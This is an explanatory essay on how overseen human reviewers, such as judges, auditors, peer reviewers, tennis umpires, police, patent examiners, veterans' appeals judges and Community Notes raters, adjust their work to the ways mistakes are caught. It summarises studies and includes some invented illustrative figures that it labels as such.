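A judge can also protect a ruling by wording it cautiously. Linguists call words such as "may", "suggests" and "apparently" hedges. Adding "sort of" to the false claim "a bat is a bird" makes it harder to refute. Intensifiers such as "clearly" make a claim easier to attack, but also more useful to lawyers who want to cite it later.

Hinkle and colleagues expected district judges to hedge more when their politics differed from their circuit's. In one of their examples, a judge wrote that the record "suggests" customs officers could carry out inspections in Canada and that it "may also be possible" to separate international from domestic travellers. The judge could have said outright that the government was able to do both.

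The researchers collected 1,527 opinions from 1998 to 2001 on criminal procedure, discrimination and environmental law. They split each opinion into its discussion of the facts and of the law, and a computer program counted the hedges and intensifiers in each part. They estimated judges' politics from those of the president or home-state senator involved in the appointment.

In the discussions of law, judges far from their circuit's political centre used more hedges than those close to it. Hinkle and colleagues put the difference at roughly 6.5 hedges against 5.5, not counting verbs, and call this an increase of nearly 20 percent, though their regression coefficient implies about 13 percent. They found no significant difference in the discussions of fact, as we would expect if judges hedge to protect themselves where appeal courts review most closely.

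Other results fit the theory less well. The same judges used about 26 percent more intensifiers in their legal discussions. Hinkle and colleagues suggest that strong claims may distract readers from the hedged ones, but had made no firm prediction about this. They had expected the effect on hedging to be stronger in judges' own words than in quoted passages. When they removed the quotations, the effect became slightly weaker, and for hedges other than verbs it was no longer statistically significant.

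The study compares different judges, because four years was too short to follow the same judge under circuits with different politics. Judges who had attended one of 14 top law schools used about 9 percent more hedges of all kinds in their legal discussions, so a modest difference in style can easily have other causes. A judge whose circuit sees the law differently also has good reason to be less sure what the law is, so she could be writing "may" because she is in doubt. The study did not measure whether hedging saved decisions from reversal.

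### Work the overseer can see

Reviewers who don't write legal opinions still produce files, and they can choose which parts of the work to do well. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, modelled this choice for a government agency whose new regulations need approval from an overseer, such as a court. The overseer can see some of the agency's work, such as its written replies to objections, but not other work, such as informal analysis that never enters the record.

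The overseer can only accept or reject the regulation. It cannot observe the regulation's quality, so it infers it from the visible work and accepts if it expects the regulation to be better than the status quo. Both sides want good regulations, but only the agency bears the burden of the work, and each extra month is a greater burden than the last. When the overseer insists on more visible work, the agency therefore cuts back on hidden work.

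For example, suppose v months of visible work and h months of hidden work produce a regulation of quality 4(√v + √h) and cost the agency (v + h)²/2. Without an overseer, the agency does best by spending one month on each. Now suppose an overseer accepts only regulations it expects to have quality of at least 9.7. For any amount of visible work, the agency adds hidden work until the cost of a little more equals the resulting gain in quality, which happens when 2/√h = v + h.

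| | Visible work (months) | Hidden work (months) | Quality | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Overseer sees only visible work | 3.75 | 0.25 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Same total time, split evenly | 2 | 2 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| Overseer sees all the work | About 1.5 | About 1.5 | 9.7 | 4.4 |

Oversight improves the regulation even though the agency spends its time badly. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson prove that this holds whenever the overseer makes the agency do more visible work than it would have chosen and the agency still goes ahead. But the agency would have produced a much better regulation if it had split the same four months evenly.

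The agency may also decide not to propose the regulation at all, if the status quo is worth 2 to it and the regulation would leave it with only 9.7 − 8.0 = 1.7. If the agency could have shown all its work, it would have kept 5.3, and both sides would have preferred the regulation. In the model, agencies therefore have no reason to hide their work. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson recommend giving overseers more expertise and making disclosure easier, and they see less point in forcing agencies to disclose.

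A disability examiner faces a similar choice if federal reviewers can count the medical reports in her file but can't tell how carefully she read them. She may order a fourth report when rereading the first three would help more. The model assumes that visible work always does some good and that the overseer draws the right conclusions from it, but real files can contain material that doesn't improve the decision, and reviewers can misread it.

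### Workpapers written for a particular reader

Auditors use the term "stylisation" for tailoring working papers to the person who will review them. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman, 2005) studied experienced public-sector auditors, who believed that different reviewers looked for very different things and tailored both the presentation and the content of their papers accordingly. The study found weaker evidence that these auditors noticed their own staff doing the same to them.

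Much of this may be harmless. *Perspectives about audit review notes*, Kindy and Udeh's survey of 56 auditors, found that the comments auditors most often received from reviewers concerned preferences and style. An auditor who puts her conclusion first because her manager prefers it that way is only saving them both time. Playing down evidence against her conclusion would be more serious.

In *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions Documented*, Tan and Yip-Ow (2001) tested whether a slanted memo sways reviewers. Auditors reviewed a memo about whether a client's major customer would pay its debt. Some read a neutral version, and others read one that emphasised the evidence for the writer's conclusion and played down the rest. The reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted.

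Suspicion can also get in a reviewer's way. *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers* (Tan and Trotman, 2003) examined how well reviewers found errors in conclusions and in documentation when the preparer had emphasised one more than the other. Reviewers' expectations sometimes helped them respond to the preparer's tactics and sometimes hindered them, depending on how sensitive they were to stylisation. The more senior reviewers were not always better. For example, a manager who knows that a junior writes beautiful files might check his conclusions more closely but miss a gap in the documentation because she assumed he had taken care of it.

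Reviewers may also be too sure that they can spot such problems. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (Harding, Hughes and Trotman, 2005) found that both staff and senior auditors were overconfident in their judgments about errors in working papers.

### Padded reviews

Tan and Yip-Ow's reviewers recognised a slanted argument, but people may be worse at recognising padding. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested this at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. In this experiment, the lower reviewers are the scientists who reviewed papers for the conference, and the higher reviewers are the people who rated those reviews.

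The researchers chose one review of each of ten papers and made a longer version of it without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out answers the reviewer had already given to multiple-choice questions. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers, none of whom had handled the paper, to rate either the original or the padded version.

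The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the originals. If we pick one rating of each version of the same review and break ties at random, the padded version ranks higher 64 percent of the time. Padding most affected whether raters thought the review covered everything it should, but it also raised scores for understanding of the paper and support for the review's claims. The 124 raters who had served as meta-reviewers, overseeing other people's reviews, rated the padded versions 0.39 points higher, so seniority did not remove the bias.

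Because assignment was random, this result is hard to attribute to anything but the padding. But the raters were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and their scores had no consequences. They might have read more carefully if an award had depended on their scores. They also had less reason to know the paper well than someone who had reviewed it.

Length can be a reasonable clue to a review's quality, since a reviewer who has read a paper closely usually has more to say. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which published articles that had received longer reviews later gained more citations. Length becomes less reliable as a clue once reviewers know that it affects their ratings, which may happen when conferences give awards to highly rated reviewers. The experiment didn't test whether reviewers pad their reviews to get higher ratings. AI models that grade text also tend to give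 longer answers higher scores.

### Telling useful reasons from padding

Reviewers still have good reason to explain their decisions in detail. A losing party needs to know why she lost to decide whether to appeal, and an appeal court can't correct a faulty step that the judge left out of the written reasons. Length alone doesn't show whether a judge is being careful or protecting a weak decision, since either may write 40 pages.

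Boilerplate and reasoning should affect the next reader differently. To test this, an organisation could take files with a known answer, plant errors in some of them, and prepare three versions of each: a brief one, one with added repetition and boilerplate, and one with the evidence and reasoning behind each step. It would then assign the versions to higher reviewers at random. If the added text helps reviewers find the planted errors, it is serving its purpose as a record. If they approve more files and find fewer errors, the text is protecting the lower reviewer while making review less accurate.

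The organisation must also include correct files, because some kinds of text might make reviewers more suspicious of everything. The correct files give the preservation rate, S, and the files with errors give the repair rate, R. The invented results below assume the lower reviewer is right 80 percent of the time.

| Version of the file | S | R | Final decision correct | Higher reviewer agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
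| Brief | 0.90 | 0.50 | 82% | 82% |
| Padded | 0.95 | 0.20 | 80% | 92% |
| Fuller reasons | 0.95 | 0.70 | 90% | 82% |

An organisation that looked only at how often higher reviewers uphold decisions would choose padding, which makes final decisions slightly worse. It would see no benefit from fuller reasons, because they lead higher reviewers to uphold more correct decisions but also to overturn more wrong ones.

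This test can be run without knowing what the lower reviewer intended. Goldberg and colleagues did not plant errors, so their experiment shows that padding improves ratings but not that it hides mistakes. An earlier experiment they describe came closer to testing this. Reviewers assessed an invented manuscript with known flaws, and editors then rated the reviews. The ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws a reviewer had reported, so they reflect some real quality. Padding half of those reviews would have shown whether editors still noticed when a reviewer had missed the flaws.

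The same method could work for court opinions, even though there is rarely a known correct sentence. A researcher could write a finding plainly contradicted by the trial transcript, word it firmly in one version and cautiously in another, and see in which version appeal judges catch the error more often.

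## How errors shift when only some mistakes are reviewed

Review is one-sided when it catches or punishes one kind of error more than the opposite kind. A lower reviewer can then avoid most criticism by leaning toward the error that is less often caught or punished, like the disability examiner whose denials seldom came back. She has little need for careful wording or extra paperwork.

### A threshold for saying yes

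Suppose a reviewer must answer yes or no and thinks that yes has a probability p of being right. A wrong yes costs her a, and a wrong no costs her b. These costs can include her own regret as well as anything her employer does to her. Saying yes has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and saying no has an expected cost of pb. She should therefore say yes when:

p > a/(a + b)

If both errors are equally bad for the reviewer, she says yes whenever yes is more likely than not to be right. If review makes a wrong yes twice as bad for her, she says yes only when she is at least two-thirds sure.

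A hypothetical examiner has 1,000 disability claims, 500 of them valid. After a normal reading, she can sort them into 400 strong claims (360 valid), 200 doubtful ones (120 valid) and 400 weak ones (20 valid). A doubtful claim has a 60 percent chance of being valid, so she approves it if both errors are equally bad for her and denies it if a wrong approval is twice as bad for her as a wrong denial. By reading more carefully, she could settle half of the doubtful claims correctly. Each of the other 100 would still have a 60 percent chance of being valid.

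| Reading | Cost of a wrong approval | Wrong approvals | Wrong denials | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Normal | 2 | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| Careful | 1 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Careful | 2 | 40 | 80 | 120 |

Careful reading reduces the cost of her errors by 40 without the penalty and by 60 with it. If the extra work costs her the equivalent of 50, she will do it only after review begins. Total errors then fall from 140 to 120, but wrong denials quadruple. A quality office that checked only approvals would see wrong approvals fall by two-thirds, but would not see that the same care without the lopsided penalty would have reduced total errors to 100.

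A high threshold for approval can be appropriate. If a wrong approval does twice as much harm as a wrong denial, the examiner should approve only when she is at least two-thirds sure that approval is correct. A high threshold is a problem when the penalties for the two errors differ only because one kind is easier to find.

### Tennis umpires and the challenge system

Researchers can rarely count both kinds of error, because they seldom know the right answer. Tennis is an exception because the Hawk-Eye system uses six to ten cameras and a computer to work out where a ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. In 2006, top tournaments began letting players challenge the umpires' calls and showing Hawk-Eye's answer on a large screen.

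*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) compares men's singles tennis matches with and without challenges. Some tournaments had used Hawk-Eye for broadcasts before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure umpires' mistakes from that period. They had 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them, including 16,812 bounces within 100 millimetres of a line.

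Hawk-Eye can expose both wrong "in" calls and wrong "out" calls, but wrong "out" calls are harder to correct. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenger wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that can't be resumed, so the umpire must either order a replay or give the challenger the point, and one of the players is often angry about the choice.

| Calls | Change once players could challenge |
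|---|---|
| Mistakes on all balls within 100 mm of a line | Down 1.1 percentage points (8%) |
| "In" calls on balls within 20 mm | Up 6.2 points, from 42.8% to 49% |
| Mistakes on balls up to 20 mm outside the line | Up 8.5 points (34%) |
| Mistakes on serves within 20 mm | Up 7.3 points (22.9%) |
| Mistakes on shots other than serves, within 100 mm | Down 2.3 points (17%) |

The overall drop in mistakes could be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant after adjusting for call difficulty and other features of the match. The shift toward calling close balls in is clearer. Almog and colleagues describe it as a 12.6 percent increase, though the rise of 6.2 percentage points is 14.5 percent of the starting rate.

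Before challenges were introduced, umpires called too few of the closest balls in. About 51.6 percent of these balls were in. The researchers cite evidence that people see moving objects as slightly further along their path than they are, which could explain the umpires' tendency to call balls out. The challenge system moved the share of "in" calls closer to the true share, but umpires made more mistakes than before on the closest serves.

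To estimate how much the umpires' priorities had changed, the researchers used a model in which umpires choose how attentive to be and how sure they must be before making a call. They concluded that umpires cared 37 percent more about wrongly calling a ball out. In the model, this figure applies to mistakes that a player challenges. Players challenged about 45 percent of wrong "out" calls, so the average increase across all wrong "out" calls is about 17 percent. If umpires cared as much as before about wrong "in" calls, they would now call a ball in when they were at least about 46 percent sure it was in, rather than 50 percent.

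Career pay doesn't explain the shift, because the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to grade umpires during the period studied. No one told the umpires to call more balls in, either. Almog and colleagues think shame and embarrassment probably played a part, since the crowd could now see a wrong call on a screen.

The model's estimates fit embarrassment better than a concern only for fair results as the reason umpires called more balls in. Umpires concerned only with fairness might also have done so, because Hawk-Eye could now fully correct a wrong "in" call. But that motive should mainly have made them mind wrong "in" calls less. In the model's estimates, they minded those calls about as much as before and minded wrong "out" calls more. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about attention.

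The shift took over a year to appear fully. It was statistically significant only in the early rounds, when tournaments use more of their less skilled umpires. Higher stakes in the later rounds probably don't explain this, because the researchers found no similar difference between major and minor tournaments. The earlier data come from only seven tournaments, so the researchers can't completely rule out other changes in umpiring over the same years.

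Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) that final decisions in tennis are "way better" with challenges. The study measures the umpires' first calls, before Hawk-Eye corrects any of them, so its findings don't mean that tennis was better off without challenges.

Baseball might be a useful comparison. Under the rules described in Quartz's *Robot umps make the big-league roster in 2026*, pitchers, catchers and hitters can all challenge ball and strike calls. Officials can usually correct either kind of mistake after the pitch, so umpires should have less reason to favour one call.

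### When only the loser can appeal

In court, a mistake is usually found only if the losing party looks for it, and some parties can afford to look harder than others. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, modelled how this affects a trial judge who favours neither side and agrees with the appeal court about the law. She wants the case to end correctly, but she also dislikes being reversed. The loser chooses how much work to put into an appeal, and more work gives him a better chance of finding a mistake if there is one.

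Suppose a worker with little money sues a large company, and the judge thinks the worker has a 55 percent chance of being right. Under the costs in Hübert's illustrations, a worker who wrongly lost would find the mistake 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for a company that wrongly lost.

| Judge rules for | Chance the ruling is wrong | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 55% | 15% |
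| The worker | 45% | 18% |

Ruling for the company is more likely to be wrong but less likely to lead to a reversal. In this example, the judge will rule that way if she dislikes a reversal at least four times as much as she values a correct result.

In general, a judge who dislikes reversal more than she values being right leans toward the party better able to appeal. If she dislikes reversal less than she values being right, she leans toward the weaker party, because the stronger one will find a mistake made against it and get it corrected. This second bias can be larger. With the same costs, a judge who didn't mind reversal at all would rule for the worker once his chance of being right passed about 30 percent. However much she hated reversal, she would always rule for him once his chance passed about 57 percent.

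The appeal court may uphold these rulings even if it knows about the judge's habit, because a failed search for mistakes is some evidence that there were none. If the worker loses and the court finds no mistake on appeal, it should lower its estimate of the probability that he was right from 55 to 47 percent, and it then has no reason to reverse.

Appeals can also make the judge work less, as in Ye's model. This happens if she cares more about being right than about avoiding reversal. If she cares more about avoiding reversal, she works harder than she would without appeals, provided her work yields reliable information. In both cases, she never works harder than she would if she had to rule for the party more likely to be right. In some close cases she works less than that, because favouring the convenient party is an easier way to get what she wants.

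The imbalance between parties appears in actual cases. Hübert reports that plaintiffs represented themselves in about 25 percent of the federal civil cases filed in 2016, while defendants did so in only about 3 percent. But the paper doesn't test whether judges respond as the model predicts. Wealthier parties may also win more often because they have better lawyers at trial, so a high success rate alone would not show that judges fear their appeals.

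### Complaints against the Los Angeles police

Police officers also make decisions that only some of the people affected can contest. A suspect knows when an officer has stopped him and can complain, but a burglary victim usually can't tell whether an officer failed to follow a promising lead.

In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) studied two changes in how the Los Angeles Police Department handled complaints. In 1998, after a scandal over crimes by members of an anti-gang unit, the department began investigating every complaint from the public. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department removed an average of 13 officers a year for misconduct between 1992 and 1997, and 60 in 1998. In November 2002, facing a huge backlog, it let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous.

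The number of arrests per recorded crime fell by 40 percent between 1998 and 2002, then returned to its earlier level by 2006. For the more serious crimes, the rate fell by 29 percent and recovered about half of the loss. Officers called the new style of policing "drive and wave".

The county's Sheriff's Department, which polices neighbouring areas, did not change its oversight, and its arrest rate varied by no more than 4 percent after 1998. A general change in crime across Los Angeles is therefore an unlikely explanation. The scandal itself could have affected policing in 1998, but public opinion can't easily explain the recovery because the department didn't publicise the 2002 change.

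The threshold rule needs one addition to explain such a large response. A penalty for wrong arrests would never stop an officer from making an arrest he was certain was right. But a complaint could hurt him even if he had done nothing wrong, because he could not be promoted or transferred while it remained open. Investigations took an average of 8.8 months in 1999. If every arrest, right or wrong, carries an expected cost of c, the officer should make it only when:

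p > (a + c)/(a + b)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0.5, the officer must be 75 percent sure before making the arrest. If c is 1 or more, he should never make it. In a 1999 survey, 80 percent of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

Victims' complaints did little to balance this pressure. In the first quarter of 2005, the department upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, but most concerned departmental procedure and only nine involved a failure to investigate properly.

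Prendergast doesn't claim that every lost arrest harmed the public. The study has no ground truth about which arrests were justified, and some of the lost ones may have been abusive. After the department relaxed its oversight, use of force per serious crime rose by more than a third. Recorded street stops rose from about 587,000 in 2002 to 869,000 in 2004. In the final quarters of 2006 to 2008, the department upheld none of the 150 complaints of racial profiling it recorded, which is little evidence that the new system was good at finding misconduct.

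There is also some evidence that the earlier system did harm. Homicides rose by 49 percent from 1998 to 2002 in the areas the department policed but did not change in the Sheriff's areas. Prendergast infers some effect from this but warns that homicides had followed different trends in the two areas before 1998.

### A second signature for patents

In March 2000, the US patent office began requiring a second examiner to check every business-method patent that a first examiner wanted to allow, but not those the first examiner wanted to refuse. These patents cover ways of doing business, such as Amazon's "one-click" ordering, and critics thought the office was granting too many bad ones.

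Such a rule changes the mix of errors even if the first examiner ignores it. Suppose half of all applications deserve a patent, and each examiner independently judges 80 percent of both good and bad applications correctly. One examiner working alone wrongly grants 20 percent of bad applications and wrongly refuses 20 percent of good ones. If two examiners must agree to grant a patent, wrong grants fall to 4 percent of bad applications, but wrong refusals rise to 36 percent of good ones, so the overall error rate remains 20 percent.

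Orozco (2012), in *Administrative Patent Levers*, reports that the share of business-method applications granted fell from 45 percent in 2001 to 20 percent by mid-2007. The office's quality reviewers, who rechecked a sample of allowed patents, reopened none in fiscal year 2001 and one in 2002. Inventors Digest's *What is the intent of the “Second Pair of Eyes” practice* reports that the error rate among allowed applications fell from 5.3 percent in 2004 to 4.6 percent in 2005, after the office extended enhanced review to all technologies that year. The review figures count mistaken allowances, so they can't show whether the office was also refusing more good applications.

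The fall in grants is weak evidence that examiners became more cautious. Second reviewers may have blocked applications that the first examiners wanted to allow. The office also began requiring database searches and added extra training in the same period, and Orozco says it isn't entirely certain that the reforms caused the decline. Court rulings probably mattered too. According to USPTO figures, by 2019 the allowance rate was higher than before *Bilski*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision on business methods.

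Even the size of the fall is hard to establish. According to *professor lemleys fixing patent office* (2012), a blog summary of work by the legal scholar Mark Lemley, the second review led to an allowance rate of 16 percent, compared with an average of 72 percent. But IPWatchdog's *Allowance Rates for Art Units Examining Business Methods* (2013) found an overall rate of 59.8 percent in the business-method units using more complete data. One unit's recorded rate rose from 5.6 to 51.8 percent as records were added to the database. These sources may cover different years and applications, so they don't give a reliable before-and-after comparison.

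IPWatchdog's *Post-Alice, Allowances are a Rare Sighting in Business-Method Art Units* (2014) reports that the appeals board reversed business-method examiners more often than examiners in two other technology groups, which is weak evidence that some refusals were wrong. However, applicants choose which refusals to appeal, and business methods may be harder to judge. A random sample of refusals would have been much more informative.

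### Sampling both kinds of decision

An organisation can reduce reviewers' incentive to favour one answer by checking random samples of both yes and no decisions, much as the US Board of Veterans' Appeals samples its drafts. The samples have to include uncontested cases, since the people who appeal or complain are often those with the most money, knowledge or determination.

Suppose a patent office decides 10,000 applications a year, allowing 2,000 and refusing 8,000. The American office estimated that its second review took about an hour per allowance, so checking every allowance would take 2,000 hours. In the same time, the office could check one in five decisions of each kind, or 400 allowances and 1,600 refusals. An examiner would then face the same chance of a check whichever way she decided, but the office would issue four-fifths of its allowances without a second review. Checking every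 allowance and one refusal in five would take 3,600 hours. An hour may be too little for a refusal, because the reviewer has to work out whether a better examiner would have found a reason to allow the patent.

If the office checked equal numbers of allowances and refusals, examiners would still have more reason to avoid wrong allowances than wrong refusals. With 1,000 checks of each kind, a wrong allowance would have a one-in-two chance of being checked and a wrong refusal only one in eight. To balance the incentives, the office would have to penalise each wrong refusal it found four times as heavily as each wrong allowance. Examiners would reasonably resent such large penalties for errors that are rarely found, and found partly through bad luck.

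The office could use the sample of 1,600 refusals to estimate fairly accurately what share of all its refusals were wrong. If 10 percent were wrong, its estimate would usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true rate. But the American office had 197 examiners working on business methods in 2007, and with that many, reviewers would check only about eight refusals per examiner, which is too few to rate individuals fairly.

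For the police, Prendergast suggests randomly checking unsolved cases to see whether officers followed up properly. This would give victims some of the protection that complaints give suspects, but thorough checks would be expensive. The Los Angeles department had more than 9,500 complaints pending at the end of 2000, and in 1999 delays alone led it to exonerate officers in 60 cases without a hearing. A department with similar resources could check only a small sample of unsolved cases, and even that would require investigating fewer complaints or hiring more staff.

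If courts checked judgments at random, the chance of finding a mistake would depend less on what the loser could spend. But reopening a case that neither party appealed would upset people who thought it was over. A court could instead use the checks only to give judges feedback, although it would then sometimes know that the wrong person had lost and do nothing about it.

Sampling also relies on the higher reviewer to recognise both kinds of mistake. If she thinks most applicants are exaggerating, she will uphold wrongful denials, and checking more denials will not help. Planted cases can reveal this bias. Sampling would not have solved the problem in tennis either, where Hawk-Eye could already detect both errors. Umpires leaned toward "in" because a wrong "out" had worse consequences, so the tour would have had to change what happened after a mistake.

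## Quality checks that score human reviewers by agreement

Random sampling lets an organisation find mistakes that nobody complains about, but someone still has to decide what counts as a mistake. If a higher reviewer or a majority decides, the organisation's accuracy score measures agreement with them. That score can stay high while people with a different standard find fault with much of the work.

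### Draft decisions at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

When the US Department of Veterans Affairs refuses a veteran's claim, usually for disability compensation, the veteran can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A veteran who loses there can go to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court rarely reverses the Board outright, but it often sends a case back for a new decision.

The Board set up a quality review programme in 1998. Staff attorneys read a random sample of draft decisions and wrote to the judge about any legal errors they found. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

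Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, tested whether the Board's quality review worked, using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Because the Board picked 5 to 10 percent of drafts at random, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have differed only in whether they were reviewed. The researchers found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back, and their estimates were precise.

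The study shows that reviewing a draft did little to protect it from criticism by the court. But this comparison can't show whether the programme changed judges' general habits. Any draft might be selected, so a judge who took more care because of the programme would have improved both her reviewed and unreviewed decisions.

One reason is that the attorneys flagged so few errors. Ho and Marcus, two of the researchers, wrote in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the attorneys found inadequate reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When the attorneys passed a draft as error-free and the veteran appealed the decision, the court rejected it about three-quarters of the time.

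Suppose veterans appeal 100 reviewed decisions, and the court would have sent back 75 of them if there had been no quality review. If the attorneys flag 6 percent of drafts, and veterans appeal flagged and unflagged decisions equally often, about six of the 100 had a flagged error. Even if the judges fix all six, and the court would otherwise have sent back every one of them, it still sends back 69.

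The Board also had a reason not to look harder for errors, since every one its attorneys flagged lowered the accuracy rate it reported to Congress. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design", because meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to placate Congress. Ames, who had run the quality review office, says in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that talented attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems."

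In 2018 the Board decided 85,288 cases, 62 percent more than the year before, and reported an accuracy rate of 94 percent. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." That remark is evidence of pressure to decide cases quickly, but it can't be used to estimate how many decisions were worse as a result.

### How 94 percent and 80 percent can both be true

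The Board could report such a high rate because it defined errors narrowly. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) testified to Congress for GAO that the attorneys looked only for errors the Board considered "undebatable". They could send a judge feedback only if most of them and their chief agreed, and the judge could ignore it. In fiscal year 2022, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts decided under the Board's newer appeals system, for an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent against a goal of 92 percent.

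From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80 percent of the cases that veterans appealed. As with the two figures for disability claims, the rates cover different cases, since veterans choose which decisions to appeal. The court and the attorneys also looked for different things. About three-quarters of the court's recorded reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations. The error the attorneys found most often in newer cases was unnecessarily ordering a case back to the benefits office for more work.

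The court's judgments aren't ground truth either. *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review* (Ridgway and Ames, 2018) reports that in fiscal year 2016, one of the court's judges upheld the Board on 19.5 percent of issues and another on 51.8 percent. Their cases may have differed somewhat, but each judge dealt with at least 250 issues, so a gap this large suggests they also applied different standards.

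Ridgway and Ames also report the outcomes of 225 issues that the court sent back in early 2011. The Board eventually granted 32 of them (14 percent) on evidence that had been in the file all along, and another 60 after new evidence arrived. So in most cases, the court's criticism did not change the Board's mind about the existing evidence. This doesn't prove that the Board was right the first time, because the same Board was deciding again.

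Between fiscal years 2009 and 2016, the share of issues the Board denied fell from 45 to 24 percent, while the share it returned to regional offices rose from 37 to 54 percent. The share it granted hardly moved. Veterans can appeal a denial to the court but not a decision to return a case for more evidence, so a judge who dislikes being overruled has a reason to return doubtful cases.

That would be review-proofing, and it would hurt veterans, because nearly 80 percent of the returned cases eventually come back to the Board. But judges may have ordered more evidence because they thought the law required it. Board officials told GAO that judges who returned newer cases unnecessarily might have been applying rules from the older appeals system because they thought this would help the veteran. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

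The Board has since adopted written procedures, in December 2024, and renamed its accuracy rate a "quality assurance rate", according to updates to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). Judges have ten days to say whether they will correct an error that the attorneys have flagged. The Board uses their answers to calculate a "compliance rate", which was high by July 2025. Tracking corrections is useful because GAO had found that the Board didn't know whether judges were making them. But the compliance rate also measures agreement, so a judge can raise it by accepting a correction she thinks is mistaken.

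The Board has refused to study how consistently its judges decide cases, citing their independence. In *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), GAO had already criticised the department for not assessing consistency. A House bill introduced in December 2025, the *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025*, would require the Board to identify in its annual report what contributes to delays and to cases being sent back.

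### Moderators and data labellers

Veterans can at least ask an independent court to review the Board's decisions. Facebook's three layers of review, as Ellen Silver described them, all answered to the company, and a moderator's score depended on agreeing with the reviewers in the layer above.

If moderators match their auditors on 95 percent of posts, and auditors match the top layer on 95 percent of the same posts, then moderators match the top layer on at least 90 percent of them. This agreement is not independent evidence that the top layer is right.

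The top layer can settle what the company's policy means, but it can't settle questions of fact, such as whether a post in Tamil is a threat or a joke. A moderator who grew up speaking Tamil may understand the post better than anyone above her, but her score still falls if she disagrees with them.

Data labellers, who tag the images and text used to train AI models, have a similar problem with clients. Milagros Miceli and colleagues interviewed people at annotation firms and reported in 2020 that quality there meant doing what the client expected. For some labels, the client is right by definition. A company that makes parking cameras, for example, can decide that a tricycle counts as a bicycle. But when a client wants photographs of faces sorted by emotion, its instructions don't determine whether a person was frightened or angry.

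Such interviews show that workers feel pressure to match the client, but not how many labels they change because of it. To find out, a firm could give two groups of workers the same images with known answers and tell only one group which labels the client expects.

### Community Notes

When no client or auditor knows the answer, an organisation may score reviewers by how closely they agree with the group. X, formerly Twitter, does this in Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts. Contributors write notes and rate each other's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In September 2022, the company began tying contributors' standing to whether their ratings matched each note's final status. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after this change in *Auditing the Auditors*.

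The final status is not a simple majority vote. X's algorithm assumes that each rating is roughly:

Rating = μ + h + i + f × g

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, h is the rater's general generosity, and i is the note's general helpfulness. The algorithm also places the rater at f and the note at g on a line that reflects ideological leanings, so f × g is positive when they are on the same side. In the version the researchers describe, X publishes a note if i is at least 0.4.

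Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and f is 0.6 for raters on one side and −0.6 for those on the other. A partisan note with g = 0.8 and i = 0 gets 0.98 from its own side and 0.02 from the other. If four-fifths of the raters are on its side, its average rating is 0.79, but X doesn't publish it because i is 0. A note with g = 0 and i = 0.4 gets 0.9 from everyone, and X publishes it.

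Under the 2022 rule, a contributor's "Rating Impact" rises when her ratings agree with a note's final status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. A contributor who wants to write therefore has a reason to predict the final status instead of giving her own opinion.

Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the months before and after 1 October 2022. They call the larger group of raters on the ideological line the majority and the smaller group the minority.

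| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Minority raters' average distance from the centre of the line | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between f × g and ratings, among 1,202 users active in both periods | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note was eventually rated helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note was eventually rated helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |
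| Average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

The correlation is especially useful because it tracks the same people over time. Ratings were fairly easy to predict from which side the user and the note were on before October, and harder to predict afterwards. Minority contributors also seem to have moved away from disputed subjects. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other contributors, although they didn't rate fewer notes overall.

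### A model of contributors who conform

To explain these changes, Alimohammadi and colleagues model a contributor who wants to give her honest rating, r, but also wants to stay close to the outcome she expects, m. Her best choice is:

Report = ρr + (1 − ρ)m

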